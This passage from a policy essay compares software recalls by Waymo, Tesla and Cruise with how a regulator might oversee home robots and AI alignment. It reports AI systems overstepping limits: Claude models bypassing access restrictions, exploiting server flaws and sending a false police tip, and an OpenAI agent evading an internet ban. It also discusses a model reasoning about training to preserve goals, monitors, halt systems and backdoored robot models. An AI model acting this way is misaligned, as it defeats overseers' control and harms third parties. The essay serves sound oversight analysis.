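| December 2025 | Moved off while a school bus still had its stop signals on | 3,067 | Update, complete in November 2025 | More violations, and a recall query in November 2026 |
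| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive | Final fix still in development at filing |
| June 2026 | Drove into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions, then an update in June | Eleven more entries into closed lanes |
| November 2026 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving | Final fix still in development |
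| November 2026 | Did not reliably stay stopped for an officer's hand signals | Apparently 4,488 | Update, complete on 6 November | Too early to judge |

Waymo recalled its software over collisions with gates and chains after it had already fixed the fault. In May 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo about seven of these collisions, and Waymo later reported nine more. Nobody was hurt. Waymo finished updating its cars in December 2024 but didn't decide on a recall until 1 May 2025. It did so "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). No car was running the recalled software by then, so the recall mainly put the fault on record.

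The school-bus recall is the closest real case to the example fleet. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature was harmless until August 2025, when Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software then sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

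Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that such events had become more frequent. All the cars had the fix by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event, and Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the company released a software fix. On 24 November 2025, NHTSA emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district reported that five of them happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Some of those cars may not yet have received the fix, since the release took 12 days, but that can't explain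 the later incidents. When NHTSA opened its recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars on 9 November 2026, it said that most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025 (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

Waymo has replied that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. One plausible explanation for the whole episode is that Waymo fixed the cause it had found while other causes of the same behaviour remained. NHTSA aims to find out through its query whether this is what happened.

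The freeway problem recurred sooner. In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made some operational changes and then lifted the restrictions. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. An update to correct both reached every car by 29 June, and Waymo resumed public freeway rides a month later, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

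Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more Waymo cars entered closed lanes. Waymo released another update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a second recall. It was still working on a remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

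None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or injury, and Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But a fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still show a dangerous behavior that two updates failed to remove.

### Installed, but did it work?

Over-the-air recalls reach nearly all affected cars. Tesla had updated 89.7% of the cars in the Autopilot recall by 1 May 2024 (NHTSA, 2025) and 98.8% by January 2026 (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026). The latter figure is probably slightly too low, because the report counts no cars as scrapped although some date from 2012. In another Tesla recall, over software that may not detect an unlatched hood, 99.3% of 1.85 million cars had the remedy by July 2026 (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554*, 2026). Estimates of the average completion rate for American car recalls, most of which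 have needed a workshop visit, range from about 60% to 75%. The gap is partly because owners of older cars respond less often, but automatic delivery surely accounts for much of it.

Software recalls can still take months to reach the last few per cent of cars. Almost five months after Tesla filed the Autopilot recall, about 209,000 cars didn't have the update. Waymo updates all its cars within weeks because it owns them. A company that sells home robots should expect results closer to Tesla's.

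Completion rates are also a poor measure of safety. Tesla's 98.8% completion rate includes cars whose drivers never switched on the one-pull setting. Waymo had installed its school-bus fix on every affected car before most of the incidents that NHTSA is now examining.

Remedies carried out in workshops sometimes fail too. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 14 complaints from an inquiry into cars that lost power braking or steering assistance after a recall inspection. Some software remedies seem to work. In early 2025 Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars whose power steering could fail when circuit boards became overstressed, and fixed them remotely. NHTSA closed its analysis in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

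### Narrow faults and broad tendencies

Tesla's steering fault had a physical cause that engineers could measure. Cruise had a similarly narrow fault in March 2023, when its software misjudged the movement of an articulated bus and one of its cars hit the back of the bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* records Cruise's finding that the scenario would not recur after an update. Testers can check whether faults like these are fixed by recreating the conditions.

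The defect "enters closed lanes" is much broader. A sign, a row of cones or a moving line of police cars can close a lane, and the car has to recognise all of them in rain and at night. Even if Waymo showed that its June update handled the April and May incidents, it would still not know how the update would handle the next kind of closure. Cruise's August 2024 recall for unexpected braking was also broad. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* traces the braking to more than one cause, including poorer sensor precision when another road user followed closely. Autopilot's problem was broader still, because it lay partly in how drivers respond to a system that usually works.

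To fix its school-bus fault, Waymo found and removed a specific conflict between two parts of its software. The recall described the defect as that conflict, but the school district was counting cars that passed buses for any reason. The fix may therefore have worked as designed without stopping cars from passing buses.

In these recalls, narrow faults have stayed fixed more often than broad ones. The evidence is weak because there are only a handful of cases, and a narrow fault may seem fixed only because the conditions that trigger it are rare. Cruise's cars also stopped operating before it was clear whether their fixes would last.

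For the example fleet, this is another reason to describe the defect as "carries hot drinks close to seated people" rather than "took a shortcut because of the speed reward in version 14". The recall would then still apply if a later version learned the same habit for another reason. Restoring last month's weights would also be a safer first step than a rollback would have been for Waymo's construction-zone fault, which affected software going back to 2022 and so left no good version to restore.

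### From the road to the living room

Cars have detailed federal safety standards, but Cruise and Waymo cited no violation of these standards in their robotaxi recall reports. They treated the cars' behaviour as a defect, and the CPSC would have to do the same with a robot's behaviour.

Traffic law mattered more because it requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing lights, so nobody had to argue about whether passing one was wrong. Austin's school district could document violations by Waymo's cars with cameras on its buses, without Waymo's data. No similar code covers what a robot does in a kitchen, and no outsider has a camera there. A robot company would have to write its own rules and count how often its robots broke them.

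Mandatory crash reports helped too. One prompted NHTSA to investigate a Waymo that struck a child near a school in January 2026, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). But passing a school bus without hitting anyone is not a crash, so the inquiry into that behaviour began with media reports, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). A reporting order for home robots that covered only injuries would also miss dangerous behaviour that hurt no one, and journalists are much less likely to report on such behaviour in homes.

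Driving is also a narrower task than housework. Waymo has worked on self-driving for more than 15 years and still couldn't keep its cars out of closed lanes with one update. A home robot's maker should expect to need several updates to fix a broad fault, and should keep measuring how often the fault occurs after each one.

The most reliable remedies in Waymo's record were restrictions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo limited driving where and when the flood risk was high on the same day that one of its cars entered floodwater. A robot company could stop its robots carrying hot drinks just as quickly, but it would find the restriction harder to keep, because its customers have paid for that function, while Waymo's passengers can take a slower route. It is also tempting to lift a restriction early, as Waymo did twice in the freeway case in 2026, and the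 behaviour returned both times.

Home robots have the advantage of moving slowly. The nearest comparison is Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner call a car across a car park with a phone. NHTSA investigated nearly 2.6 million cars with the feature and found about 100 minor crashes and no injuries, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon feature after software updates*. Tesla released six updates, some of which changed the neural networks that detect obstacles, and NHTSA closed the inquiry in April 2026 without a recall. *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) reports that NHTSA said closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect.

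A robot that bumps into furniture might reasonably get the same treatment. Low speed is less reassuring when the robot is holding hot tea or a knife, or could fall on someone. A robot can usually stop more easily than a car on a freeway, though stopping can still make it spill something or fall.

NHTSA's letter to Tesla would be a good template for the CPSC. NHTSA asked for weekly figures on use with and without the remedy, and for the tests behind each change. A robot company could report robot-hours and close passes for each model version, provided it had started counting them before the recall.

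## Monitoring and recalls as oversight of AI alignment

NHTSA could demand Tesla's test results because Tesla's software was driving cars. The agency would have had no such power over software that only wrote text. Product safety law may therefore be one of the stronger tools for overseeing AI, at least when the AI controls something people buy.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. The example fleet has an alignment failure. Its maker wanted deliveries to be quick and careful but rewarded only speed, and the resulting model reaches past children while holding hot tea. The CPSC could order a remedy without referring to alignment.

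### What outsiders can demand

Most public knowledge about misbehaving AI models comes from the companies that made them. At OpenAI, any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and an internal safety group settles disagreements among staff, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described its Claude models taking actions they should not have taken on real websites. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request, and some of the detail. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it concerns catastrophic risks, and most misbehaviour is far less serious.

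A home robot company must report possible hazards, and the CPSC can order a remedy without first finding what went wrong inside the neural network. People outside the company therefore have a legal right to learn how the robot's AI behaves and to have it changed, a level of oversight that applies to very few AI systems.

In the United States, however, that right belongs almost entirely to officials, because companies' hazard reports are usually confidential.

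### Five steps, and the weakest of them

Overseeing a deployed AI system requires detecting a behaviour, attributing it to a cause, deciding whether it is acceptable, correcting it if it is not, and verifying that the correction worked.

| Step | What the law provides for a home robot | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A duty to look into complaints, but no general American duty to monitor | Poorly, unless the company chooses to count |
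| Attribute | Power to demand records, but no clear duty to keep old model versions | Poorly, if the company deletes them |
| Decide | A test for defects in the US and for dangerous products in the EU | Well enough in principle, but slowly |
| Correct | Repair, replacement or refund, with updates that reach nearly every robot | Well |
| Verify | Progress reports that mostly count completed repairs | Worst of the five |

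A process like this is much less likely to succeed than most of its individual steps. Suppose there is a 60% chance of detecting a fault, an 80% chance of attributing it correctly, and a 70% chance that a regulator or company decides to act. The update then reaches 97% of robots and has a 50% chance of removing the behaviour for good. Multiplying these gives a 16% chance that any given robot ends up without the fault. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate where more effort would help. Delivering the update to every robot would raise the result to only 17%. If better checking led the company to retry failed fixes until 80% worked, the result would be 26%.

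OpenAI went through the same steps much faster in September, on its own computers. 日本時事新聞 reports that a research agent with no permission to use the internet found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days while it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of barriers. The human decision still took far longer than the detection, though the equivalent decision at the CPSC has usually taken more than three months.

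### Misbehaviour that hurts nobody

The CPSC's authority depends on a risk of injury. A company would therefore have to report a robot that falsely tells its owner it has turned off the stove, but not one that falsely says it has wiped the table. An alignment researcher would want to know about the false claim about the table too, because the same tendency may be behind both.

The cases in Anthropic's October report resemble the table. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed tokens and fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to avoid one of its tools' limits. The company found minimal real-world impact. It describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's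 Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

A home robot's planner that tends to work around obstacles might unlatch a child gate that was in its way. The maker would have to report that, since a toddler could follow the robot into the kitchen. But the maker might have seen dozens of harmless workarounds before then, and American law would not have required it to report them. EU law is somewhat broader, because a company's safety assessment has to cover what its product learns, but it too is about risks to health and safety.

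Requiring reports of every disobeyed instruction would overwhelm an agency with fewer than 500 staff. The agency might be able to handle reports limited to cases where a robot gives false information about a safety task, bypasses a barrier, or tries to get around a limit set by the owner or the safety-rated control layer. These cases are rare enough to count and serious enough to justify review.

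### Waiting for the maker to notice

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). They then found it in their records, marked as spam.

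*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays press reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened. The tip did no known harm to the investigation.

A company can keep records that nobody reads. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and the company found the fourth case, from January, only in August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

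A regulator that depended on Anthropic's reports would not have heard about the January case for seven months, even though nobody was hiding it. The CPSC can later penalize a company for not knowing what a careful investigation would have found, but that doesn't make the report arrive sooner. The case came to light because an outsider requested the records, which is a good argument for letting outsiders make such requests more often.

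### Has the tendency gone, or only the symptom?

After the example company trains its model to pass the dummy test, the robot may still reach past a child on the floor or, when carrying a hot iron, past a child on a chair. Waymo's school-bus fix may have failed in a similar way, by removing only one of several causes of the behaviour.

Tsai and colleagues explain that a pass shows only that an action satisfied one version of the rule, given the evidence the system had at that moment. A fairer test would use two sets of scenes, one of them hidden from the company. If the new version takes the shortcut in 1% of runs in the scenes the company trained on and in 45% of runs in the hidden ones, the company hasn't fixed the underlying problem. The CPSC's Fast Track programme requires a tested repair but doesn't require testing on hidden scenes.

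Oversight gets harder if a model's behaviour depends on whether it seems to be in training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a language model that occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its present actions will affect later training. In the paper's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals. Højmark and Newman, who work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that it keeps those goals and can act on them later.

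A recall that ends in retraining and a test is the kind of occasion when such a model would behave well. This is a distant worry for today's home robots. A movement model as small as Redwood almost certainly can't reason like this, and there appears to be no report of a robot's planner doing so. The evidence on GLM-5.3 comes from reading that one model's transcripts, and it doesn't show that the reasoning led to harm.

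Product monitoring would help with this problem because it continues in real homes after testing ends. If robots took the shortcut in 2% of dummy tests and 20% of real deliveries, the company would know that its tests were misleading, whatever the reason. Monitoring wouldn't catch a model that misbehaved only rarely. Højmark and Newman want outsiders to study models throughout training, not only once they are finished. Apollo has a commercial interest in this, since it offers a monitoring product, but the reasoning is sound. No product safety law gives a regulator a routine right to watch a robot's model being trained.

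### Correcting the model itself

A recall corrects a product. AI companies and governments have also withdrawn whole models, without using product safety law at all.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and three days later it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about a day, and customers had nothing to install because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers. Nobody ordered OpenAI to withdraw the update. The CPSC could hardly have done so even if ChatGPT had been a consumer product, because flattery creates no obvious physical hazard.

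On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The models returned on 1 July. The order shows that the government can take a model off the market very quickly. But export controls are meant to restrict who gets a technology, and they are poorly suited to fixing it. A product safety order would normally follow a hearing and could let the company keep selling a corrected version.

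The third case is a company's power to stop its own models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Every research job needs permission each time it requests output from a model, and the system refuses any job marked as stopped. The delay arises because the system briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests (凤凰网, *OpenAI部署AI“控制室*, 2026). OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down the models its customers use.

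Robot companies could copy most of this, but not the last part, because a robot can't always stop as safely as a chatbot can. A robot that stops receiving commands while carrying a pot of soup downstairs is a hazard, and Li and colleagues point out that no filter can correct a physical action after the fact. A robot's halt system should therefore switch to a simple onboard routine that puts down the load and moves the robot out of the way.

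OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and notes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI had one safety review before its staff could use a model from research and another before public release. No American law requires this much of a robot company before it changes how 10,000 machines move around children. However, the reviewers work for OpenAI, and a committee of its own foundation's board oversees them.

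### When the cloud model is withdrawn

Suppose the example robots use another company's cloud-based language model as their planner, and a government orders the developer to withdraw the model.

Each robot is active three hours a day, so on average 1,250 of the 10,000 are active at any moment. If one in ten of those is holding something hot, sharp or heavy, 125 robots lose their planner while doing so. Tsai and colleagues stress that cancelling a task doesn't undo what the robot has already done. It may have left a pan on the burner or a wet patch on the stairs. Without the planner, the robot has to keep a record of such hazards and deal with them, or at least alert someone.

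The robot company would then want to restore service quickly, probably by connecting another developer's language model. This could be the riskiest update it ever makes. The new planner might respond differently to an instruction such as "take that over to Sam", and the company might have only a weekend to test it. A withdrawal meant to protect people could therefore put a barely tested model in every home. The company should choose a second planner in advance and test it with every release, which would add to its costs but be much safer than improvising.

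Some owners will lose more than a convenience in a recall. A robot that fetches water for someone who can't walk is close to a medical aid. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) cites research in which people became attached to social robots within weeks and suffered measurable distress when they lost them. It also proposes limited rights for some companion robots, including protection against arbitrary deactivation. A duty to notify owners would address most of the same concern without giving the robots rights.

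Something similar has already happened without a government order. In December 2024 Embodied, the American maker of an $800 children's companion robot called Moxie, announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through. Moxie depended on a language model in the cloud and would be unable to hold a conversation without it. Embodied later released software that let owners with some technical skill run their own server.

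An order to withdraw a model can take effect too suddenly if the model runs in the cloud, but may never take full effect if it is stored on the robot. The supplier can stop selling an on-board model and a regulator can ban it, but the weights stay on every robot that doesn't download a replacement.

### Reforms and their price

Requiring an event recorder is the easiest reform to defend, because the recorder would preserve the evidence needed to determine what caused an injury. The EU has required one in every new car since July 2024. The extra storage might cost $100, or 0.5% of the price of a $20,000 home robot.

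The main drawback of monitoring is the loss of privacy. Once a robot keeps recordings of a kitchen, insurers, the police and divorce lawyers will ask for them, and a law passed to protect children from injury could lead to everyone else in the home being filmed. A 2015 US law partly addresses this problem for cars by making the data in a car's event recorder the property of the owner or lessee. Others generally need that person's consent or a court order to access it. A robot law should go further, because guests and children also appear in the recordings. It could require images to stay on the robot unless someone reports an injury.

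A shared incident database would help most where several companies use the same model, since each company may see too few contacts to notice a pattern.

Companies will fear that their reports will be used in lawsuits. American aviation has dealt with a similar fear since 1976 by having NASA, which doesn't punish pilots, collect reports of near misses and remove the names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise pilots for unintentional violations that they report, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A robot database could work the same way for near misses, while injuries would still go to the regulator under the company's name. However, the public would not learn which company's robots had nearly hurt someone.

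A safety case before each major update is harder to get right. Ning and Ding would reassess robots after major software updates, after about a year of use, and when users report significant changes in how people relate to the robots. But someone has to decide which updates are major, and the example company would have called its faulty update a minor improvement in speed. A better trigger would be a measured change in behaviour, such as robots passing much closer to people in a standard set of scenes. Even then, the value of a safety case, like that of the update plans the FDA approves, depends on how well someone checks it for gaps.

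The usual objection to such a review is that it delays fixes, and this has some force. If the company had to wait a week to send out a fix, the faulty version would cause about two extra contacts in the example fleet, with a one-in-27 chance of a scald. If the fault were more dangerous, the delay would be indefensible. The rule should therefore let companies restore an earlier version or switch off a function immediately and explain why afterwards. They should have to wait only before releasing newly trained weights, which are the fixes most likely to cause new problems.

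Small makers can also fairly complain that safety cases cost them more per robot. If each major update needs a $100,000 safety case and a company makes four such updates a year, the annual cost is $40 per robot for a fleet of 10,000 and $800 per robot for a fleet of 500. Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because their robots can burn a child just as badly as any other. It would make more sense for the supplier of a shared model to write most of the safety case once, and for each robot company to add only what is particular to its own machine.

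Independent test access may be the best value of the five reforms. A laboratory can buy three home robots for $60,000, whereas it can't buy an unreleased research model. It also needs the right to install earlier software versions, permission to publish its results, and protection from lawsuits based on the robot's terms of use. Most trade secrets would stay secret because the laboratory can run the model without reading its weights. The laboratory could also keep its test scenes hidden, so this is the only one of the five reforms that directly addresses the difference between a symptom and a tendency.

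Finally, legislators could extend recall powers to the model itself. The EU has partly done so through Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Like the Act's other rules on general-purpose models, this power probably covers a robot's language model but not its small movement model. In the United States, it is unsettled whether the CPSC has any authority over a model's developer.

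A power to withdraw models is too broad because one model may serve robots, hospitals and schools. If a model plans badly only when a robot carries hot liquids, withdrawing it everywhere would do far more harm than good. A narrower power would suit robots better. The regulator could require the developer to warn every robot company that uses the model, stop supplying the faulty version for robots, and keep the previous version available while those companies switch.

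### One channel into every home

Nearly all of this depends on over-the-air updates, which make recalls quick and almost complete but can spread a fault just as efficiently. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand because they couldn't start up to download a fix. If a bad update cut the example fleet off from the internet, 50 technicians each visiting five homes a day would need 40 working days to reach all 10,000 robots.

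Releasing each update to 100 robots for a day would catch crude faults, such as robots falling over, but not a fault that bruises someone once in 100,000 hours. It would also do little against an attacker who tampers with the update itself. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to network software from the American company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The updates carried the company's valid digital signature, and the code stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a one-day trial would have missed it.

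A robot company has to protect more than its own servers. Gong and colleagues describe how a model file with a hidden backdoor, or a compromised cloud service, can make otherwise sound robots move unsafely. One attack they review uses a tampered version of a security package for ROS 2, software that many robots share. Shared training data is another source of risk. According to Li and colleagues, a single collection pools about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions, and developers have trained at least one widely available robot model on it. Bad demonstrations in such a collection could affect robots from companies that have never dealt with one another.

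Regulators have good reasons to push companies to install safety updates automatically, but this makes robots more vulnerable to malicious updates. A robot that accepts a fix without asking its owner will also accept a malicious file that looks like one. If an intruder controls the update channel, the company loses the means it would have used to carry out the recall.

Some safeguards are inexpensive. The company can require two people with separate keys to approve each release. The robot can store last month's model weights and revert to them when someone presses a button on its back. An off switch that no software can override should stop the robot safely even if everything else has failed, provided it can't hurt anyone by falling when it loses power.

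The hardest choice is whether the maker should lock the safety-rated control layer's force and speed limits at the factory. Locking them would stop an intruder from removing the limits from 10,000 robots in one night, but it would also stop the maker from lowering them that quickly if they turned out to be too high for a toddler.
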